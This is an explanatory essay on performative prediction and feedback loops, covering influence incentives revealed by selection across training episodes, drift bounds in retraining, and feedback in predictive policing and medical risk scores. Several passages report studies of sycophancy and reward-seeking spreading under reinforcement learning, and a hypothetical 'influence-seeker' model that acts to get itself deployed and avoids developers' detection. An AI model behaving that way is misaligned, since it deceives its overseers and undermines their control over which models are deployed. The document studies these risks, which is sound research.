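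The reward table suggests why. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 0.5 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly and earns −0.5 each time, which lowers the estimate again. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed close to −0.07. In runs that passed, the agent defected steadily and its estimates settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

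This failure occurred only when the researchers started the agent in a cooperative state and gave it one artificial memory of having defected twice in a row. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. Even so, the result shows that scoring each step separately doesn't guarantee that influence is cut within an episode. If the market publishes 24 every week and the coach companies need a week to respond, each week's forecast benefits from the steadiness that the previous one created, and single-week scores credit the forecast of 24 with that benefit.

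### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a service that recommends news articles, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step:

1. The simulator draws a user. Types with greater loyalty to the service come up more often.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article the user will click and puts an article in the top position.
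3. The user clicks an article according to their interests.
4. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article grows.

The recommender's accuracy can therefore improve because it gets better at predicting clicks, because users' interests become more concentrated, or because hard-to-predict users become a smaller part of the audience.

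The researchers trained 20 learners, each with its own copy of the simulated users, and ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Matching trials used the same random seeds. Every ten steps, the outer loop ranked the learners by accuracy and copied the more accurate ones over the less accurate ones, without adjusting their settings.

With population-based training, accuracy rose faster. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted almost entirely of one user type.

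Faster learning alone could explain why users changed sooner, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Users changed less with population-based training than without it when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that the outer loop revealed.

The experiment tests whether selection adds to changes in users' interests that the researchers built into the simulator. Showing an article always increases interest in it, and users cannot lose interest for reasons of their own. The results therefore cannot show that real recommenders change their users. The pattern held for other rates of change, provided that the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the audience changed faster than people's interests.

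### Moving learners between environments

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves the learners through separate copies of the environment. With 20 learners and 20 copies, each learner takes one step in a copy and then moves to the next. If there are more learners than steps between rankings, no learner returns to a copy before the next ranking. A learner that gives up some of its present score to improve later conditions therefore helps a competitor instead of itself.

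Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. In the Q-learning experiment, no run with context swapping produced mostly cooperative behaviour. The method was less reliable with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulator, the method did not noticeably reduce the changes in users under population-based training, and it made learning worse under ordinary training. The copies began with identical users who then drifted apart, so a learner that had adapted to one audience moved to another with different interests. The researchers concluded that the method did not suit this environment. This is a serious limitation because real audiences also differ.

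In the market example, the developers could move predictors from town to town each week. If the coach companies took a week to respond, a predictor that forecast 24 would move on before the crowd became steadier, and its successor would benefit instead. But if the crowd became steadier in the same week, the predictor that forecast 24 would benefit before it moved, and the comparison would still favour 24. Moving the predictors also would not reduce a forecast's influence on the town.

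### How this applies to current systems

The unit tests show that changing the training algorithm can reveal an incentive even when the loss stays the same, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. Some of the tests used hundreds or thousands of learners, while a developer choosing among a few checkpoints makes far fewer comparisons. However, a developer may repeat the choice for years and have data from millions of users, which would make even a small advantage detectable.

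Research from 2026 gives a better account of how selection makes a behaviour more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that spread in reinforcement learning although the reward does not target them. They show that the change in a trait's average level follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

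Here s is how strongly a member of the population shows the trait, and ω is how much more common that member becomes. The selection term is the covariance, Cov, which is positive if members with more of the trait become more common. The transmission term is the average change in the trait among the members that selection leaves, where Δs is the change in each one.

The equation also works for a population of predictors. Suppose the predictors for four towns with steadier crowds forecast 18, 20, 22 and 24, an average of 21. Their expected squared errors are 65, 60, 57 and 56. The developers replace the worst predictor with a copy of the best, so the forecasts become 20, 22, 24 and 24 and the average rises by 1.5. They then publish these forecasts and retrain each predictor on its own town's counts, which changes the forecasts to 20, 21, 22 and 22 and lowers the average by 1.25. Retraining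 therefore cancels most of the increase from selection. The fixed adjustment in the earlier example had a larger effect because retraining left it in place.

In Soubki and colleagues' language-model experiments, the members of the population are possible answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, with another person's suggested answer included in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. They measured sycophancy by how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested a different wrong answer.

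When the suggestion was right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. A model that would otherwise guess among four options does better by following a suggestion that is right half the time. Agreeing with the suggestion was therefore correlated with reward, so it became more common. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured change.

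Selection can only increase a trait that already occurs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this fact to predict how reinforcement learning will change a model's behaviour. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the model's answers, its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to g × π × (1 − π), where g is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives. For the same advantage, the log-odds grow about 25 times faster at a prevalence of 50% than at 1%. In the report, predictions using both prevalence and advantage were more accurate than predictions from the starting model's behaviour alone.

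For market forecasts, this suggests that selection for influence would start slowly if few predictors overstated the crowd, speed up as more did, and slow again once most did. However, the equation describes answers within a training run, and the report includes no test of it on choices between deployed models.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and collaborators, studies which training pressures make traits more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures those pressures, and the researchers tested it on several training procedures and models. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in a mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can begin as a very rare kind of reasoning and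 still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough.

Experiments on whether this happens have had mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that their grader favored one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differed, so this does not refute the original finding, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

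A model that seeks reward within each task still has no incentive to change the data for a later training round, but selection for deployment could create one. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical "influence-seeker", a model that acts to get itself chosen for deployment, even if it earns less reward in training. If developers repeatedly reject models that visibly seek reward, they may end up favouring models that avoid detection. This argument about incentives has no experiment behind it, but it extends the problem from accuracy to any criterion developers use to choose between models.

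### Caring about later episodes without a reward

In all the cases so far, something compares results across episodes or lets one episode's effects enter another's score. A model could also learn a goal that extends to later episodes even if nothing rewards it for doing so. "Make accurate forecasts" is a simpler goal than "make an accurate forecast this week and ignore every later week". If both goals lead to the same forecasts in training, they receive the same scores. A predictor that had learned the simpler goal might later publish a less accurate forecast to make future attendance easier to predict.

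The usual reply is that training would remove this behaviour, because a predictor that gives up accuracy now has a higher loss, and gradient descent adjusts it to reduce that loss. In the supervised unit test, ordinary training almost never led a predictor to give up accuracy in this way. Redwood Research adds that planning for distant results takes extra reasoning. That reasoning might gradually disappear if it never affects what a model does in training.

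The reply is strong when the predictor has to give up reward during training to gain influence. It is weaker when the predictor would give up reward only after deployment, since training cannot penalise a forecast that the predictor has not yet made. Redwood Research also warns that even a slight concern for the long term could matter if acting on it sacrifices almost no reward.

Influence can also have no effect on the forecasting error, as in Bengio and colleagues' random walk. Gradient descent on that error would then neither train the predictor to steer nor stop it from steering. Its behaviour would depend on its starting parameters, the other examples in its training, and how it generalised from them.

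## Does cutting each episode bound drift over time?

Retraining on public records raises the predictor's forecasts from 10 thousand visitors towards 20 thousand, even if the market's developers never choose between predictors by their deployed error and the predictor has learned no goal that reaches beyond the week. Drift is how far forecasts or outcomes are, after many rounds, from what they would have been without the forecasts' influence. Here 10 thousand visitors would have come anyway, and the drift is another 10 thousand.

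It would be convenient if a within-episode cut kept drift small by itself. The argument that it does has three steps:

1. No episode rewards the predictor for its influence.
2. The influence in each episode is therefore small.
3. Small influences add up to a small total.

Cutting influence within each episode is meant to make the first claim true. Selection based on deployed results can make it false again. Even if the first claim stays true, the other two may be false.

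### Influence that nothing rewards

The size of a forecast's influence depends partly on how people respond to it, and a training rule does not change their response. If the feedback strength b is 0.9, an honest first forecast of 10 thousand brings 9 thousand extra people in its first week, even though training never rewarded the predictor for attracting them.

Cutting influence within each episode can change which forecast the market publishes, but it does not always reduce that forecast's influence. In the market where high forecasts made attendance more erratic, a predictor rewarded for its influence would have settled on a forecast of 16 thousand and drawn 8 thousand extra people. Retraining with the cut ends at a forecast of 20 thousand, which draws 10 thousand extra.

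Farquhar and colleagues tested a cut in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, on the view that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by being useful. The cut changed the score that population-based training used to rank the recommenders. Instead of the users' actual interests, the score used one of three substitutes:

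- the interests users had at the start;
- the interests they would have developed if the service had recommended articles at random;
- a simple rule under which each user's favourite kind of article becomes slightly more popular at every step.

The researchers ran each method for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. They measured the change in interests by cosine distance, which compares the proportions between interests and ignores their overall size. All three substitutes slowed the change, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and loyalty changed about as fast as before.

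The users' interests still changed, however. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, so their interests changed somewhat even when a service with no learning recommended articles at random. No change to the training incentives could remove that drift. Interests also change faster when users see the same topic more often, as they do with an accurate recommender. The cut removed the reward for changing users' interests, but the recommender was still rewarded for accuracy, which changes those interests as a side effect.

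Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving recommenders between copies of the environment, shows the same effect. It slowed learning at first, so users' interests changed less than without it. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests ended up changing more. A short trial would have wrongly suggested that the remedy reduced drift.

### Adding up the rounds

Now suppose that the influence in each round really is small. Let F₀ be the forecast that the developers would publish if forecasts had no influence, and let G(F) be the forecast that retraining produces after they publish F. The total drift has a limit under two assumptions:

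1. Publishing F₀ for one round shifts the next forecast by at most d, so |G(F₀) − F₀| ≤ d.
2. Retraining is a contraction with a factor q below 1.

The first shift is at most d. The second is the distance between G(F₀) and G(G(F₀)), which is at most q times the first, or qd. The third is at most q²d, and so on. After t rounds, the drift is therefore at most

d + qd + q²d + … + qᵗ⁻¹d = d(1 − qᵗ) / (1 − q),

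which never exceeds d / (1 − q).

| Feedback strength b | First shift d | Factor q | Limit d / (1 − q) | Actual drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 90 | 90 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 3.3 |

Shifts and distances are in thousands of visitors. With positive feedback, every shift goes the same way and the limit is exact, but with negative feedback the shifts alternate in direction and partly cancel.

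The market's drift is b / (1 − b) times the stable signal. At b = 0.95, the forecasts eventually draw 19 extra visitors for each one who would have come anyway, and at b = 0.99 they draw 99. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the first shift but makes the total nine times as large. Developers who measured the influence of one round would therefore learn little about the drift unless they also knew q.

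Without contraction, even a tiny influence can add up without limit. Suppose b = 1 and a small market attracts only 100 people when it publishes no forecast. Each season's forecast is then 100 higher than the last, so after a hundred seasons the drift is 10,000. If the shifts had gone up or down at random, they would mostly have cancelled, leaving a typical total of about 1,000. Retraining makes them all go the same way because it fits each forecast to a crowd that the previous forecast enlarged.

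So the limit on drift depends on how people respond and what data the next round uses. Cutting influence within each episode can help by changing that data. In the original market, the forecasts of an oracle trained only on hidden weeks don't drift. If published forecasts also create a habit of coming, the first shift in the oracle's forecast is 2 thousand and q is 0.2. The limit is then 2 / (1 − 0.2) = 2.5 thousand, which is how far that oracle's forecasts rose.

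The same arithmetic applies to errors in training. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) considers retraining that misses the best model by at most η in each round. If exact retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most α each round, the long-run distance is at most η / (1 − α). Here α = b, so errors of up to 1,000 visitors per round give a long-run distance of at most 2,000 visitors at b = 0.5 and 10,000 at b = 0.9. These errors come on top of the drift, since the stable point has already moved away from the no-influence forecast.

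### When the world is also changing

Attendance can change for reasons unrelated to forecasts, such as the town growing. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model each round's data as a mixture of one part that responds to the deployed model and another that changes independently of it. The stable point then moves from round to round, and retraining has to follow it.

The total extra loss from retraining, compared with deploying each round's stable model, has an upper bound that grows with the initial distance from the stable point plus the total distance that the point later moves. The bound is also divided by 1 minus the contraction factor, so it is larger when feedback is strong. If the market's stable signal grows by a thousand each season and b = 0.5, the stable forecast rises by 2 thousand each season. Retraining settles at a constant 4 thousand behind the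 stable forecast and then underestimates every crowd by 2 thousand.

Adding data that forecasts cannot affect weakens the feedback. In Lee and Zrnic's model, if a share α of the data is independent of the forecasts, the contraction factor is multiplied by 1 − α. Suppose the developers pool their counts equally with those of a similar market that never publishes a forecast and averages 10 thousand visitors. A feedback strength of 0.9 then acts like 0.45 in retraining, and the forecast settles at about 18 thousand instead of 100 thousand. The new forecast is still far too low for the market that publishes it, where more than 26 thousand people would come.

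### Several predictors at once

Drift can have a limit for each predictor separately but not for all of them together. Suppose two companies forecast attendance at the same market, and traders pay attention to both:

average visitors = 10 + 0.5 × first forecast + 0.5 × second forecast.

If the second company always publishes 10 thousand, the first company's forecast settles at 30 thousand. But if both companies start at 10 thousand and retrain each season, both forecasts rise by 10 thousand every season without limit. Each company would measure its own feedback strength as 0.5 and might wrongly conclude that drift had a limit.

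Mahrous and Di Pietro analyse such systems with what they call the reflexivity matrix. Each entry limits how far one predictor's deployment can move another predictor's best model. The spectral radius of the matrix is the factor by which each application of the matrix scales a disturbance in the long run. If the radius is below 1, there is exactly one stable set of models, and retraining converges to it from any start. All four entries for the two companies are 0.5, which gives a radius of exactly 1.

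The pattern of influence matters as well as its strength. Suppose four predictors form a ring in which each affects only the next, with a strength of 0.8. An earlier test takes the square root of the sum of the squared influences, which is 1.6, so it cannot guarantee convergence. Mahrous and Di Pietro's test uses the spectral radius, which is 0.8, so it does guarantee convergence.

Even when retraining converges, the distance from the stable point may grow at first. For example, suppose two predictors each affect their own data with a strength of 0.5, and the second also affects the first's data with a strength of 3. The spectral radius is 0.5, so retraining converges. But if the first starts at its stable forecast and the second starts 1,000 away from its own, the first will be 3,000 away after one round and still 3,000 away after two. Its distance shrinks from the third round on. A market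 with limited space would have to accommodate the temporary increase.

A system with a radius above 1 may still not fail, because the matrix contains upper limits on influence and the actual influence may be weaker. But no general guarantee can extend past 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy systems just above that threshold in which predictors that see only their own data accumulate losses in proportion to time, whatever method they use. The proof covers a limited period, which lengthens as the system approaches the threshold.

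Estimating the matrix for a real system would be difficult because developers would need to know how one predictor's data would have changed if another company had deployed a different model. A holiday that affected both companies' figures could easily be mistaken for influence between them.

### Four meanings of "bounded"

"Bounded drift" can mean any of four things: retraining settles on a fixed forecast, the effect of the starting forecast fades, forecasts stay close to what they would have been without influence, or outcomes remain acceptable. The market can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose its square can safely hold 30,000 people.

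| Feedback strength b | Does retraining settle? | Does it forget its start? | Long-run distance of forecasts from 10 | Largest long-run crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 20 |
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | 90 | 100 |
| −1, starting from 10 | No | No | 0 and 10 in turn | 10 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 in alternate seasons | No | Yes | 6.5 and 11.5 in turn | 21.5 |

At b = 0.9, retraining meets the stability theorem's conditions and converges from any starting point, but the resulting crowd is more than three times what the square can hold. At b = −1, retraining never settles, and the square is empty half the time but never overcrowded.

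*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) uses credit-scoring data to simulate how a lender's predictions change later repayment, and describes a similar failure to settle. With one setting of the simulated response, retraining converges to the performatively optimal model. With another, it alternates between two models, staying within a limited range but never converging, even though the simulated lender knows exactly how borrowers respond.

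A probability forecast cannot drift without limit, because by definition it stays between 0% and 100%. This limit offers little reassurance, since the forecast can still drift from likely to almost certain. Hardt shows that the market's retraining rule can also describe a yes-or-no event, if s, b and the forecast apply to its log-odds. Suppose an event has a 73% chance without a forecast, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1. With b = 0.5, retraining settles at log-odds of 2, or 88%. With b = 0.9, it settles at log-odds of 10, or more than 99.99%.

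Developers can also make a system stable without keeping its forecasts near the no-influence forecast. If they allow random mixtures of models, a stable mixture can exist at b = 1, where no single forecast is stable. Suppose the market publishes a forecast of 0 half the time and 20 thousand the other half, and the crowds average 10 thousand and 30 thousand respectively. Each forecast is 10 thousand too low, but no single forecast would have had a smaller squared error on the combined data, so the mixture is stable.

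Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a method that finds nearly stable mixtures with far fewer deployments than earlier methods. This helps a platform that gathers plenty of data every day but can release only a few dozen models a year. The method works for any response if the loss is convex. It meets a stricter definition of stability, which the mixture of 0 and 20 thousand fails. In the market with b = 1 and a ceiling of 60 thousand on forecasts, only the ceiling meets the stricter definition, so the method would approach the forecast with the largest drift the rules allow.

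Farina and Perdomo also prove that, under the stability theorem's assumptions about the loss and the response, the average of such a mixture is itself a stable model, so developers can use it in place of the mixture. This holds up to the point where retraining stops being a contraction. Just beyond that point, finding even an approximately stable single model is PPAD-hard in general, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026).

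Developers see little sign of how far a settled predictor has drifted. Perdomo notes that someone looking at a well-calibrated predictor's forecasts and outcomes might think it was just very accurate and had no influence.

### A penalty on large forecasts

The contraction argument says nothing useful about the market when b is 1 or more. Hardt offers a way to control retraining in such cases, provided that part of the outcome does not depend on the forecast. The developers add a penalty to the squared error, equal to δ times the square of the forecast. The best forecast is then the average count divided by 1 + δ, so

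next forecast = (s + b × last forecast) / (1 + δ).

Machine learning developers often use this kind of penalty to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Here it weakens the feedback, because a change in the last forecast now changes the next one by b / (1 + δ) times that amount. Hardt proves that retraining converges from any starting point exactly when |b| < 1 + δ. The forecast then settles at s / (1 + δ − b).

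Suppose b = 1.5 and δ = 1. The penalty halves the original records' average of 10 thousand, so the first forecast is 5 thousand. The next forecasts are 8.75, 11.6 and 13.7 thousand, and they settle at 10 / (2 − 1.5) = 20 thousand. This is the same forecast as in the original market, but here it brings 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 thousand people. The final forecast doesn't depend on where retraining started, but it is only half the actual attendance, and the square is overcrowded.

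The developers cannot fix the error by doubling the published figure, because a forecast of 40 thousand would bring 70 thousand people. Whenever retraining settles, the crowd is 1 + δ times the forecast. A larger penalty therefore reduces the crowd by limiting the forecast's influence, but it also makes the forecast more misleading, because the forecast is a smaller share of the actual crowd. With δ = 3, which is twice b, the market forecasts 4 thousand visitors and 16 thousand come.

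### Estimating the drift from two retrainings

Developers can still estimate the feedback strength from three successive forecasts when they use a penalty. The forecasts of 5, 8.75 and 11.56 thousand rose by 3.75 and then 2.81 thousand, and the second rise is 0.75 times the first. Multiplying 0.75 by 1 + δ = 2 gives a feedback strength of b = 1.5. The stable signal is 2 × (8.75 − 0.75 × 5) = 10 thousand.

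Hardt uses these estimates to calculate the forecast that would be stable without a penalty. Here it is 10 / (1 − 1.5) = −20 thousand visitors, which solves the equation but is impossible as an attendance figure. The estimate of the stable signal is more useful because it shows what attendance would have been without a forecast. The developers could then calculate the drift without withholding a forecast from the public.

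If the feedback strength changes even slightly between the two retrainings, however, the estimates can be badly wrong, and the error can't be detected from three forecasts alone. Suppose there is no penalty and b rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after the first season, perhaps because more traders have started to read the forecast. The forecasts are then 10, 15 and 19 thousand. The second increase is 4/5 of the first, so the method gives b = 0.8, a stable signal of 7 thousand and a stable forecast of 35 thousand. The correct figures are now 0.6, 10 thousand and 25 thousand.

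Changing feedback does less to weaken Hardt's guarantee that the starting point's influence fades with retraining. With a penalty, the guarantee holds as long as the absolute value of b / (1 + δ) stays below a fixed limit under 1. But if the feedback changes irregularly, the forecasts may never settle. The guarantee then means only that the forecasts of two predictors with different histories would move closer to each other.

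### Keeping the proportions instead of the numbers

Some uses of forecasts depend only on how cases compare with each other. For example, a video platform needs to know which videos to place first, but may not care whether its predicted watch times are right in minutes. For such uses, Hardt proposes normalization, which rescales all predictions together to a fixed overall size after each retraining. This stops the forecasts from growing and leaves only their direction, meaning the proportions between them.

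Hardt measures the error as the angle φ between the deployed predictions and the stable signal, treating each as an arrow with one coordinate per case. An angle of zero means that the proportions are exactly right. Let α be the strength of the stable signal, and let b be the feedback strength, which must be the same for every case and not negative. After t retrainings,

tan(φₜ / 2) ≤ (b / (α + b))ᵗ × tan(φ₀ / 2).

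The fraction b / (α + b) is below 1 however strong the feedback is, so the angle shrinks to zero unless the first predictions point exactly opposite to the stable signal.

Suppose a northern and a southern market would attract crowds in the ratio 8 to 6 without forecasts, but the first forecasts reverse this ratio to 6 to 8. The organisers publish each pair as index numbers whose squares add up to 1, so the stable signal is (0.8, 0.6) and the first forecast is (0.6, 0.8). With α = 1 and b = 9, the first retraining gives (0.8 + 9 × 0.6, 0.6 + 9 × 0.8) = (6.2, 7.8), which becomes (0.62, 0.78) after rescaling. The southern market's forecast is still higher, but by less. After seven retrainings the northern market's forecast is higher, and the proportions continue to approach 8 to 6. With b = 99, the northern market's forecast takes about 70 retrainings to overtake the southern market's.

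This is a strong result because it holds even when the response to the forecast is many times stronger than the stable signal. Hardt concludes that if clicks on a platform depended 90% on display ranking and only 10% on quality, repeated retraining would eventually settle on quality. But convergence may take too long to be useful, and the result concerns only proportions, so attendance at both markets could still be far higher than it would have been without forecasts.

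The assumption of equal feedback also matters. Hardt extends the theorem to feedback that varies between cases and over time, but only if forecasts in the right proportions produce a response in the same proportions. Two markets whose traders react with different strengths do not meet this condition.

Ordinary retraining can then reverse the ranking of two markets. Suppose the northern market has a stable signal of 10 thousand and a feedback strength of 0.2, and the southern market has 8 thousand and 0.6. Their forecasts settle at 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 thousand and 8 / 0.4 = 20 thousand. The southern market, which would have been less popular without the feedback, now has both the higher forecast and the larger crowd. A council that used the forecasts to choose where to run an extra bus would send it there, and the attendance figures would seem to confirm the choice.

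A large enough penalty would restore the original order. With δ = 1, the southern market still has a slightly higher forecast than the northern market, 5.7 thousand against 5.6 thousand. With δ = 2, the northern market has the higher forecast, 3.6 thousand against 3.3 thousand, and the crowds are 10.7 thousand in the northern market and 10 thousand in the southern. The order changes at δ = 1.2, but developers could not calculate that value without estimating each market's stable signal and feedback strength separately.

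## Feedback loops in policing and medical forecasts

Police departments act on forecasts when they patrol the areas with the highest predicted crime, and hospitals do when they treat the patients with the highest predicted risk, just as a council does when it runs an extra bus to the market with the higher forecast. These actions change the records that developers later use to retrain the model. In all three cases, the loop can run even if the model has no incentive to influence people.

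In policing, acting on a forecast mainly affects which crimes officers record. Acting on a medical forecast affects what happens to the patient, which can make the forecast more or less likely to come true.

### Drug-crime forecasts in Oakland

PredPol is a program that predicts where in a city crime will occur. Its published algorithm adapts a model of earthquakes, in which each shock makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, write the predicted rate for an area as

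μ + Σ θω e^(−ω × age).

Here μ is the area's background rate. The sum covers the area's past incidents, and "age" is the time since each one. In the model, each incident triggers an average of θ further incidents, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. A crime that nobody reports or discovers has no effect on the forecast.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve*, examined what this algorithm would have predicted for drug crime in Oakland, California. They first compared police records with an independent estimate of drug use, which combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city. In 2010, neighbourhoods in two largely non-white, low-income parts of Oakland had about 200 times as many drug arrests as those elsewhere, although estimated drug use varied far less between neighbourhoods.

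They then ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. Its forecasts would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. This part of the study uses real records, but it contains no feedback loop because no officer acted on the forecasts.

Lum and Isaac also simulated a feedback loop. Whenever the algorithm flagged a location, they increased that day's recorded crime there by 20%, on the assumption that officers find more crime where they spend more time. The algorithm then learned from the enlarged counts. Compared with a run without the extra incidents, the predicted crime rate in flagged locations rose relative to other locations, even though the simulated patrols increased only recorded crime.

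The estimate of drug use is open to question because it places drug crime where users live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, the human rights research group that worked on the study, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The loop also doesn't depend on the estimate, because extra discoveries in the flagged locations would make later records unrepresentative even if the first records represented crime perfectly.

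*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a randomized controlled trial in Los Angeles. According to The Markup (2021), an investigative news outlet, PredPol's founders found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or police analysts chose the hot spots. This is evidence against the claim that the software was worse than the analysts. But analysts often work from the same police records, so similar results could mean that both methods were affected by a feedback loop, or that neither was.

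### An urn with two districts

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with a Pólya urn, a standard model of processes in which past results make similar results more likely. Imagine one officer who covers two districts, east and west. The urn contains a red ball for each incident on record in the east and a black ball for each one in the west. Each day:

1. The department draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
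2. The officer patrols the matching district.
3. The officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
4. If the officer discovers one, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime, so a district with 60% of the crime should get 60% of the patrols.

The urn does not reliably reach that split. If the east gets 60% of the patrols, it also supplies about 60% of the new incidents, so its share has no tendency to return to half, and the department can keep patrolling forever without learning that the districts are the same. The long-run split is random and follows a beta distribution set by the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With six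 red balls and four black ones, the east gets 60% on average, but the west still has about a one in four chance of getting more than half.

A small difference in crime rates has a more extreme effect. If the rate is 10% in the east and 11% in the west, the west should get 11/21 of the patrols, or about 52%. But its share of new incidents is always higher than its current share of patrols:

| Patrols in the west | New incidents from the west |
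|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

Ensign and colleagues prove that the west's share eventually approaches 100%. The west has slightly more crime per visit, but the urn counts incidents without dividing by visits, so the west's count depends on both its crime rate and the number of patrols it already gets.

The theorem describes a final state that may take very long to reach. Leaving chance aside, if the two districts start with equal records, the west's records must grow about 30-billion-fold before the west gets 90% of the patrols. If the rates were 10% and 20%, an 81-fold increase would be enough. For districts with nearly equal rates, early chance discoveries therefore matter more in practice than the final state. The process is faster if the system discards old records, because new ones then make up more of the data.

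Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two Oakland districts with an urn model, removing each ball with a probability of 1% per day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. The district with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls, and the runner-up started with 379. Their estimated daily drug-use incidents were 3.69 and 2.82, so the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols. Its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

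Reports from residents reduce the problem, because they reach the police wherever the officer is, but they don't remove it. Suppose the true rate is 20% in the west and 10% in the other district, and the department gives reports and discoveries equal weight. The west should get two thirds of the patrols, but the formula in the paper gives it 73%. For the two Oakland districts, the same formula gives the busier one about 60% instead of 56.7%. These errors are modest, but calculating them this way assumes that patrols don't affect how often residents report crime.

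### Deciding which incidents to count

The proposed correction discards some of the incidents that officers discover. If the officer goes west on 90% of days, the department drops each discovery in the west with a probability of 90% and each discovery in the east with a probability of 10%. Over 1,000 days with a true rate of 10% in both districts, the numbers are:

| District | Patrols | Discoveries | Discoveries kept |
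|---|---|---|---|
| East | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| West | 900 | 90 | 9 |

The records now show equal crime. If the west's rate were 11%, the department would keep an average of 9.9 of 99 discoveries there, which gives the correct ratio of 11 to 10. Survey statisticians get a similar result without discarding anything. They weight each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. In the example with equal rates, dividing the discoveries by the patrol shares gives 10 / 0.1 = 100 for the east and 90 / 0.9 = 100 for the west.

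Residents' reports need different treatment because they do not depend on where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues do not filter these reports, and they give full weight to those from the district that the officer did not visit.

The correction works on the data, so a department could use it without access to the prediction software's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it by simulating a year of PredPol's algorithm 300 times, with the algorithm training each day on the previous 180 days of data. Without the correction, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct rates. With it, they still fluctuated considerably, but around the correct rates.

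The correction's main limit is that it adjusts for how often officers visit a district, not for what they do there. If the districts have equal crime but officers in the west stop twice as many people per patrol and so record twice as many offences, the corrected records will show twice as much crime there. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries and reports both follow the true crime rate, but acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is noisy and varies by area and type of crime. They also expect technical difficulties when there are many districts and the chance of patrolling any one of them is small. A district that is never patrolled supplies no discoveries to reweight, just as the market's cancelled wet weeks supplied no counts.

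The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a forecast of high crime may prevent some of the crime it predicts by sending more patrols to the area. Those patrols also discover more of the crime that still occurs, which can make the forecast look correct. The total number of recorded crimes would not separate the two effects.

### Treatment that makes a risk score look wrong

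A good medical risk score can distort the data later used to retrain it. It identifies patients in danger, doctors treat them, and many recover. The records then contain patients who looked very ill but did well, so a retrained score rates similar patients as low-risk.

Suppose a group of patients would have a 40% risk of deteriorating if doctors had no score. Doctors treat more of them when the score is high, which reduces the risk by half a percentage point for each point of the score. This is the market's rule with s = 40 and b = −0.5. The first score is 40%, and the actual risk falls to 20%. Repeated retraining then gives scores of 20%, 30% and 25%, and later scores settle at about 27%.

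The final score of 27% is accurate, but it describes the patients' risk after the treatment that the score prompts. A doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk. The score alone doesn't distinguish these patients from a group whose risk is 27% with or without treatment.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem mathematically. The existing score influences the doctor's intervention, which adds a causal path from the patient's features to the outcome. Replacing the score removes or changes that path, so the new score is miscalibrated. In this analysis, repeated updating can either settle on a score that predicts its own effect or alternate between two values.

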